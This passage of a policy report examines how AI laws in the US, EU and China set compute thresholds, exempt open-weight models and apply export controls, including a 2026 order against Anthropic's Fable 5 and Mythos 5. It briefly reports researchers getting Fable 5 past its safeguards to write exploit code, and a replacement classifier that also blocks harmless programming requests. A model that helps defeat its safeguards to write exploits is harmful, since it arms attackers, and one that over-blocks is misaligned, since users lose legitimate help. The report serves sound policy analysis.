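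The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, and affiliates' revenue counts too, so a developer like Alibaba would meet the revenue test through its shopping business even if it gave every model away. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales would not meet the test, or even reach the federal bill's second tier, which requires revenue over $50 million as well as heavy spending. New York's original test, which looked at spending on computing, would have handled this start-up better.

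A small company with $20 million in annual revenue would struggle to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations per second would need roughly 69 million hours, costing nearly $140 million at $2 an hour. If investors paid for this, the company would be an ordinary frontier developer. It would have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an auditor.

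Those reports can be short. In Illinois, an ordinary frontier developer has to give its website, a way for the public to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says a developer can include all this in a model card, the description developers usually publish with a model anyway. Under the federal bill, a developer of any size that fails to publish a report could still face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

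The thresholds treat a non-profit much like the small company, because none of them depends on whether a developer makes a profit. Suppose a foundation receives $80 million a year in grants and trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP on a donated supercomputer. It falls below the $500 million threshold in state law, so it has only the basic duties. Under the federal bill, its three-year income of $240 million exceeds the $50 million threshold if grants count as "gross revenues", which the bill doesn't define. But it would also have to reach $1 billion in "amounts paid or incurred" on AI, and it isn't clear that the value of a donated computer would count.

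Universities may get more protection in some states. New York's original act had narrow carve-outs for academic institutions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The FRONTIER Act has none, so a university that trained a large enough model would be a frontier developer.

### Who is the developer of a distributed project?

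A volunteer network is harder to classify. Suppose 100,000 people connect their home graphics cards to train one model, and each card does 30 trillion useful operations per second. If sending data between the cards took no time, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over a year. In practice it would slow them down a lot, and no volunteer project has trained anything near this size. If one did, someone would have to write the transparency report, and it is unclear who that would be.

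The person who designs and starts the training run is the most likely to count as the frontier developer. California's law and the federal bill cover whoever "initiated the training", so that person could be covered before the model is finished. New York's definition may be narrower. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) summarises it as "a person who has trained" a frontier model.

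Each owner has a good argument that they are not the developer. In this example, an average owner supplies about 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, and might have no say over the data, design or release. A prosecutor could reply that the owners trained the model together, but treating each of them as the developer would require 100,000 transparency reports for one model.

The network as a whole could also count as the developer. Courts can often treat people who organise for a common purpose as an unincorporated association, even if they never formed a company. This works much better for a network with members, rules and a shared bank account than for strangers who download a program and leave whenever they like.

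The federal bill's wording adds another difficulty because a frontier developer has to be an "entity", which the bill doesn't define. Elsewhere the bill refers to "each person or entity" that wants to become a licensed verifier, which suggests that an entity is something other than an individual. An organiser who acted alone could therefore argue that the bill doesn't apply, though this argument would be weaker in New York, where the definition uses "person".

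The network would probably never count as a large developer, whoever the developer is taken to be, because it sells nothing and its members pay for their own graphics cards and electricity. The members' incomes wouldn't count toward its revenue either, since affiliates have to control one another or have a common owner. The network would have only the basic duties, which an organiser could meet with a model card and an email address for incident reports.

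A project with participants in several states might have legal obligations in more than one of them. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" there, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. One participant's graphics card in Brooklyn might be enough to meet that condition.

An organiser can settle most of these questions by setting up a non-profit to run the project. The non-profit would be the developer, so the organiser would be less likely to pay a penalty personally. Regulators would also know whom to contact. Some volunteers may prefer that regulators have no one to contact, and distributed training could help them avoid enforcement altogether.

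### How thresholds fail

Legislators base thresholds on computation because a developer can calculate it before training starts and so know which rules will apply. Testing what a model can do takes longer and gives less certain answers. Thresholds also spare small developers from hiring lawyers to find out whether they have any duties. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models".

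But the largest developers don't always make the most dangerous models, and training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 score about the same on Epoch AI's index, but all four measures would treat them differently because Grok 4 is above 10²⁶ FLOP and Kimi K2.5 is far below it. If the computation needed for the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after.

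The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it to keep up with more efficient training. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the figures at least every two years and would have to consider gains in efficiency. If those gains let a small developer build a dangerous model below 10²⁶ FLOP, Congress would have to change the law to cover that model. Open-source developers may see this as a safeguard, since no official could extend the rules to them by lowering the threshold. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, a new department would keep revising its criteria.

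Distillation gets around the threshold more directly. If Epoch AI is right that 4 billion tokens are enough, distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND formula, or about 1/130,000 of the threshold. The developer also needs a model to start from, but can download one.

New York's original act also counted a smaller model as a frontier model if a developer had spent at least $5 million distilling a frontier model into it, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. A careful developer could have avoided this rule by spending less. The amended definition, as Pozza and colleagues and IRMI give it, includes only the 10²⁶ threshold.

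When a developer fine-tunes someone else's model, it can be unclear how much computation to attribute to that developer. The federal bill counts the original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a company publishes a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a hobbyist fine-tunes it for a weekend. The hobbyist has trained a frontier model if the original run counts towards their total, but that total is tiny if only their own computation counts.

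The second reading is more plausible, because a frontier developer is an entity that has trained a model "using" the required amount of computation, and the hobbyist used almost none. It is also easier on open-source communities, which do far more fine-tuning than training from scratch. Under this reading, though, the hobbyist doesn't have to publish a report even if they have removed the model's safeguards, and the company's published report describes the safer original model.

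The FRONTIER Act would deal with altered models only in an emergency. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a frontier model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could order its developer to stop developing, deploying or using it. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also apply to fine-tuned and merged versions of the model, and to later models trained largely on its outputs, even if making them took too little computation to meet the threshold.

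The order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. A stranger who downloaded the weights a month earlier and fine-tunes them alone may not be acting in concert with anybody, so the order might not bind that person even though it would cover their model.

Training thresholds also exclude the computation used to run a model after training, unless the developer uses the answers for further training. Reasoning models often do better when they can work on a problem for longer, and a user can run many copies and keep the best answer. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of active parameters, so a model with 49 billion active parameters would have to generate roughly a quadrillion tokens to use 10²⁶ FLOP. A volunteer group could afford some of this extra computation,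 and a large company a lot.

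## Exemptions for open models in Europe, the United States and China

The American laws with compute thresholds treat open and closed models alike. The European Union's AI Act gives some open models lighter duties, and the US federal government reportedly leaves open models out of a voluntary safety review. A large company that publishes its weights can qualify for these exemptions, and a volunteer project can fail to qualify because of its licence. China's main rules on generative AI have no exemption for open models, but they apply to services offered to the public rather than to published weights.

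### What the EU counts as an open model

The AI Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689, puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. Such a model can do a wide range of tasks, and other developers can build it into their own products. The provider is whoever places the model on the EU market under their own name, whether they developed it themselves or had someone else develop it.

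In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission suggested a rough test under which a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is a thousandth of the American one. Training BLOOM took 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so a community project of the same size would probably count today.

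Giving a model away doesn't avoid the Act, because a provider can place a model on the market free of charge. But the Act only covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity". A hobbyist who publishes a model with no business behind it may therefore not be a provider at all. The Act doesn't define where a hobby ends and commercial activity begins, though, and a non-profit can't assume that it falls outside. (Separate exclusions cover scientific research and military use.)

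Article 53(2) contains the exemption for open models. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider doesn't have to publish the training data or the code, so the EU's test is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition.

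Many downloadable models still don't qualify for the EU's open-source exemption because of their licences. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires special permission once a product has a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have required such permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so they wouldn't qualify. A provider may ask users to credit the original developer, and may forbid specific dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate.

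### Which duties fall away

The provider of an open model that meets these conditions doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or separate documentation for companies that build on the model. A provider outside the EU also doesn't need to appoint a representative there.

| Duty under the AI Act | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
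| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The copyright policy has to explain how the provider complies with EU copyright law, including how it respects website owners' decisions to opt out of having their work used for training. For the public summary, the provider fills in a Commission template, listing the main datasets and the internet domains from which it took the most content. A large company lists the top 10% of domains by volume, while a small one lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

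EU legislators kept these two duties because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data. The summary is easy to write for a volunteer project that already publishes its dataset, but harder for a company that publishes weights and keeps its data secret, so the duties burden the least open providers most.

The Act has a separate exemption for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. The Act does not cover a system released under an open-source licence unless the system is high-risk, does something the Act prohibits, or needs a transparency notice because, for example, people talk to it directly. A volunteer who publishes an open-source tool for sorting job applications would probably have to follow the high-risk rules, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

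The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can fine providers from 2 August 2026. A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### How charging money forfeits the exemption

A provider that charges for its model loses the exemption, because the Act denies its open-source exemptions to any product whose developer makes money from it (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025, *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*). This condition comes from recital 103, one of the explanatory passages before the articles. Article 53 itself doesn't mention payment. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals don't create rules by themselves, so a provider could challenge how far the condition reaches.

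The Commission interprets monetisation broadly. It includes offering a model free to academics while selling licences to businesses, and requiring users to buy technical support or hand over personal data for purposes other than security and compatibility. It doesn't include uploading a model to a public repository, selling an optional service that people don't need in order to use the model, or sales between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees and at most €2 million in turnover.

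Many companies publish weights and also sell access to a hosted copy. They can argue that the hosted copy is optional, since anyone can run the downloaded weights without paying them. A volunteer project that only accepts donations has a stronger argument, because nobody has to donate.

### Systemic risk

An open model loses the exemption if it has "systemic risk", which under the Act means that its abilities are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can try to show that the model doesn't have systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users.

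Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 3% less than the EU threshold. The estimate is too uncertain to establish whether the model is below the threshold. The Commission also counts computation used to generate artificial training data, which an outside estimate may not include. If V4-Pro is below the threshold and has a suitable licence, DeepSeek must have a copyright policy and provide a summary of its training data. If the model is above the threshold, DeepSeek must also test it for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

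Few volunteers will train a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the companies whose models they build on get no exemption under the Act for an open licence above that threshold. These companies must also reduce the risks from a model they can't recall once it is released.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Open-source communities care a great deal about when fine-tuning makes someone a provider. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. For V4-Pro, the threshold would be about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A home graphics card that does 30 trillion useful operations per second would need roughly 3,400 years to reach it.

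If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model would take 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, as calculated in the previous section, which is far below both cutoffs.

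Someone whose modification exceeds the threshold becomes the provider of the modified model. If the original model had systemic risk, they take on the full duties of a provider of such a model, including notifying the Commission. Otherwise, their documentation and data summary only need to cover the modification.

The one-third rule settles a point that the American bills leave unclear, and it favours volunteers. But like the federal bill on its more lenient reading, it does not cover a hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards, because that takes very little computation.

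### The American framework of August 2026

The US federal exemption depends on a document that the government hasn't published. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of advanced models (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".

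A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. The partners get the model early so they can repair weaknesses in important systems before attackers exploit them.

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. It prohibits using this process to create a compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Because the list includes publication, the order gives no authority to require permission before someone posts weights online.

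Officials added the distinction when they presented the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and expressly doesn't restrict open models after release. Axios' sources attended or heard about the meetings and spoke anonymously. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who gave the same account of the exemption.

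The agreement between these reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people knew the contents and the reporters may have shared some sources. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency, relays American press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm the exemption. It adds that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, likewise reported that officials had told companies they were considering adding open-weight models to the review.

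Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House had shared a draft and received edits, but let nobody, including the companies in the room, scan or photograph the final version. Companies still didn't know exactly how the government would define a covered model. One source described the definition as little more than an assumption that developers know a frontier model when they build one.

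More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the text, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). It was still secret on 6 October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found.

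Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government's index of those records lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had argued in August that a final agency decision of this kind is a public record.

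The exemption could still change. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days (until about 1 February 2027) to recommend how to oversee AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Its chair, Jay Clayton, has warned that people can put open-source models to "nefarious" uses once they are public, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He didn't propose ending the exemption in those remarks.

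### What an exemption from a voluntary review is worth

No law requires anyone to submit a model, so the exemption doesn't relieve open developers of a legal duty. It mainly affects timing and reputation.

A company that takes part may delay its release by up to 30 days. During that time it has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. A company planning to publish weights could meet these requirements, since the weights stay private until release. A volunteer project that shares every version as it goes couldn't, because its contributors already have copies. The exemption means such projects don't face a review they would have had to refuse.

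However, an exemption may drive customers away from open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that developers worry buyers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Companies that work with open weights don't know whether they may voluntarily submit a model for review. If they can't, a hospital that wants a reviewed model would have to buy a closed one. If the government published the framework, open developers would at least know whether they can join.

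Signatories to the separate White House Accord agreed in December to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The published milestones include no exemption for open models, so a signatory such as Meta could skip the government's review for an open frontier model and still be committed to the accord's controls.

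### China regulates public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

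A provider has to use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property and get consent to use personal information. It also has to remove illegal content and keep the model's output in line with "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and the provider has to register its algorithm with the authorities.

These duties are the same for open and closed models. A small team in Shanghai that builds a public chatbot on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen is the chatbot's provider and has to control its output, even though Alibaba trained the model. If the team only fine-tunes Qwen for its own research, Article 2 excludes the team.

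The Measures don't specify whether publishing weights counts as offering a service. A laboratory that only uploads weights has a good argument that it isn't offering one, because other people run the model and produce the content. But the companies behind China's best-known open models also run chatbots or sell access, so regulators can regulate them through those services.

Official guidance can also steer developers towards particular open models. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published requirements that services offered to the public, if built on someone else's model, use one registered with the authorities. A start-up following them could build on a registered Chinese model but not on an unregistered foreign one, even if both were free to download.

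China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, adds a general article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure and to improving ethical rules and risk monitoring. The article does not require a licence to train a model or publish its weights. China's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, treats open models as a possible source of risk, since a flaw in one can spread to the products built on it.

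### An economic model of the legal line

Legislators who exempt open models have to decide how open a model must be to qualify. Qiu and colleagues use a two-player game to study how that decision affects what companies release. A "generalist" has built a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" may fine-tune it for a particular market. Before they play, a regulator announces the openness threshold for an exemption and a cost that the generalist pays if its model doesn't qualify.

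Openness, written ω, runs from 0 for an unreleased model to 1 for a fully open one. The regulator's threshold is θ and the cost of missing it is p. The game has three steps:

- The players bargain over δ, the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model.
- The generalist chooses ω, or withdraws from the market.
- The specialist decides how much to improve the model, from its starting performance α₀ to a final performance α₁.

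Revenue equals final performance. The generalist's payoff is:

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

The last term applies only if ω is below θ. As the model becomes more open, the generalist gives up revenue, δ, in exchange for a better reputation, ε. It pays more to document and release the model, but less to run it for customers, at a cost of c per unit of performance. The specialist's payoff is:

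(1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

The specialist keeps the rest of the revenue. Its improvement costs fall as the model becomes more open, because it can work on the weights directly, but it has to pay for running the model itself. The best final performance for the specialist is:

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

The table shows an example with a reputation benefit of 0.1, a running cost of 0.01 and the generalist's share fixed at one half. "Closed" means an openness just above zero.

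| Starting performance | Openness | Final performance | Generalist's payoff before any penalty | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (weak) | Closed | 0.10 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.034 | 0.144 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.041 | 0.344 |
| 1 (strong) | Closed | 1.00 | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.19 | −0.150 | 0.814 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | −0.851 | 1.235 |

Without regulation, both generalists keep their models closed. If the regulator sets the threshold at 0.5, the developer of the weak model loses only about 0.015 by opening it that far, so any larger penalty is enough to make it do so. The specialist gains much more than the generalist loses.

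If the regulator instead requires full openness, the same developer would lose money by complying. It keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, or withdraws if the penalty exceeds 0.049. The stricter definition of "open" therefore leads to a less open model. The developer of the strong model won't open it even halfway, because it earns too much from selling access.

In the full game, the players also bargain over their shares (δ), and regulation can raise the generalist's share. Some developers of strong models then comply, and part of the benefit moves from them to the specialists. For weak models, the right combination of threshold and penalty can leave both players better off than no regulation. If both are set too high, the generalist pays the penalty or leaves, and openness does not increase.

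The results fit what companies do. Google publishes open models that are less capable than its best closed ones, and OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss and GPT-5. The results also suggest that the EU exemption changes few decisions. It saves open providers the cost of some documents, and only for models below 10²⁵ FLOP. That saving is small compared with the revenue from a successful closed model.

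The model treats more openness and better performance as good, so it leaves out the harm a published AI model could do. It also includes only one generalist and no rival companies. Because its developer wants revenue, it is a poor guide to the behavior of volunteers who publish everything on principle. A strict definition has little effect on them, since they already meet it.

### Should open models be exempt?

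Some supporters of an exemption think governments should regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, made this argument against California's SB 1047 in 2024. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that a law shouldn't hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb. The developer of an open model has even less control than a motor manufacturer, because anyone who downloads the model can alter it.

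The comparison with a motor works best for models that need a lot of further work to become dangerous. It works less well for GLM-5.3, which could produce working attacks on Firefox, because a motor can't design a bomb. Rules on use also can't be enforced against users whom nobody can trace.

Another common argument is competition with China, as reflected in the title of a July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that developers who want to run their own model increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek, partly because American companies publish weights irregularly. Legal duties on open releases might make American companies publish even less.

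Critics of the August framework think its exemption for open models helps China. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models largely overlap (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the exemption could give Chinese companies a boost. But Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the same article, said the voluntary American review was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. Removing the exemption would mostly affect American open developers, because Chinese ones could still ignore the review.

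The strongest argument against an exemption is that a dangerous ability is equally dangerous in an open model. In its 2024 essay *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, Anthropic argued that rules should follow measured risks and treat open-weight models differently only where testing shows that they carry more or less risk. The company later endorsed California's SB 53, which has no exemption for open models. Under risk-based rules, the developer of a small open model would have few duties because the model can do little harm, while the developer of a highly capable one would have the same duties as the developer of a closed equivalent.

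Anthropic sells closed models and competes with open ones, so it has a commercial interest in this position. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but open developers have a better objection. A company with a closed model can watch for misuse and block customers, and a neutral rule that requires such safeguards would be much harder to follow for a company that publishes weights. Testing is also expensive for a small developer. A size threshold can address that expense more precisely than an exemption for open models, which would also spare a company as rich as Alibaba.

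The Manhattan Institute proposes giving large laboratories the antitrust protection they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation, if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. Volunteer developers couldn't claim the antitrust protection, but they would get a steady supply of tested models to build on without paying for the tests.

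## Why export controls stop hosted models but not published ones

Under US export rules, a company may need a licence to send technology abroad or share it with foreigners, but the rules don't cover most software that anyone can already download. American open-source developers also benefit from this exclusion, which is older than any law on AI. In June 2026 the government used the export rules to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. Anthropic could comply because it kept the weights on computers it controlled. If it had published them, it could not have withdrawn the copies that people around the world had downloaded.

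### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

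On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times (2026), which reprinted Bloomberg's report, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

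Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the government's side, saying that the technique could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

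Anthropic later tried the same tasks on eight other models, and all of them could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in showing that the technique was harmless. But if its results are right, the order withheld an ability that foreigners could easily get elsewhere.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5 by letting Anthropic provide it without a licence to a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the arrangement covered major US companies and government agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

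By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company could add the classifier for every user at once because every request passed through its servers.

### How the government can control one company's model

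The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The bureau usually adds a new control by publishing a rule, but it can also privately send a company an "is informed" letter saying it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment.

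The bureau has often used these letters to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the Anthropic letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national and applied to models that no export control had previously restricted.

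The legal provisions that Lutnick cited were much narrower than his order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that one of them, section 744.22, concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied the order to everyone who wasn't a US citizen or lawful resident, so Canadian programmers lost access too.

Lutnick also cited a part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In a letter on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him whether the department had followed the Act's public notice process. They also asked whether other public models, "including open weight models", had the same ability and remained unrestricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

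Export law covers two kinds of transfer. A company exports technology when it sends it out of the country. It makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. For example, if an engineer in San Francisco gives controlled designs to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to India. (It doesn't apply to colleagues who are lawful permanent residents.)

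### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lawyers doubted that Anthropic exported anything when it answered a foreign customer's question. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code.

Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover remote access.

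It is hard to see why prompts should count as a release just because customers can use them to extract a model's abilities through distillation, as the government could argue. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with working out a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes do this with a lot of work, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports.

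The comparison is imperfect because distillation is a practical way to copy a model's abilities, as Anthropic's complaints about Chinese companies suggest. This gives the government a good reason to want control over access, but it doesn't show that existing law provides that control, since the copy is a different model with its own weights.

Rozenshtein considers two other things the government might control. Weights are the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights wouldn't affect customers who only send prompts. It would mainly affect foreign employees who work with the weights directly, some of whom might be best able to fix a safety problem.

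The other possible export is the model's output. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled cyber weapon might count as an export. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter named the models but didn't identify any dangerous outputs. The theory also doesn't apply to a foreigner who runs downloaded weights at home, because no American company supplies the answer.

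No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. The Act exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review, so Legion's case would have been harder to win than a challenge to a typical regulation.

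Legion dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 7 July 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The department could therefore send a similar letter to another company and make the same legal argument. A California judge ruled for Anthropic in August, but that case concerned the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. The judge found that decision to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

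### The exclusion for published material

Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations excludes most published, unclassified software and technology from the rules. "Published" means that the public can get it and pass it on without restrictions. Posting a file on a public website is enough, and the person posting it doesn't normally need government permission.

In June, a programmer in Toronto couldn't use Fable 5, but this exclusion meant they could still download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and run it without anyone needing a licence. The department couldn't restrict gpt-oss-120b without changing its regulations, because its power over an item ends once the item counts as published. Kimi K2.7 was even harder for the department to control, because a Chinese company had made it.

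If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights on 9 June, thousands of people could have downloaded them by the evening of 12 June. The department might still have tried to stop Anthropic from running its own copy for foreigners, but a company in any other country could have offered the same model. Customers such as Legion could also have run it on their own computers.

The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion for Fable 5 itself, because the regulations exclude software that has spread widely. This argument seems weak for a hosted model. Many people had used Fable 5, but none could get or share a copy.

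Open-weight models may not count as published either if the developer gives the weights only to approved researchers or forbids them to share the files. A developer can therefore lose the exclusion for published models because of a restrictive licence, just as it can lose the EU's exemption.

Export controls can also affect volunteer projects before they publish their work. Suppose a project trains a model that needs an export licence, and its members share early versions in a private chat group. Sending the weights to a member in Brazil would be an export, and giving them to a Brazilian student in Boston would be a deemed export. The members could rely on a separate exclusion for fundamental research, which covers work that researchers intend to publish and haven't agreed to restrict. A project that posts every version publicly wouldn't need this exclusion.

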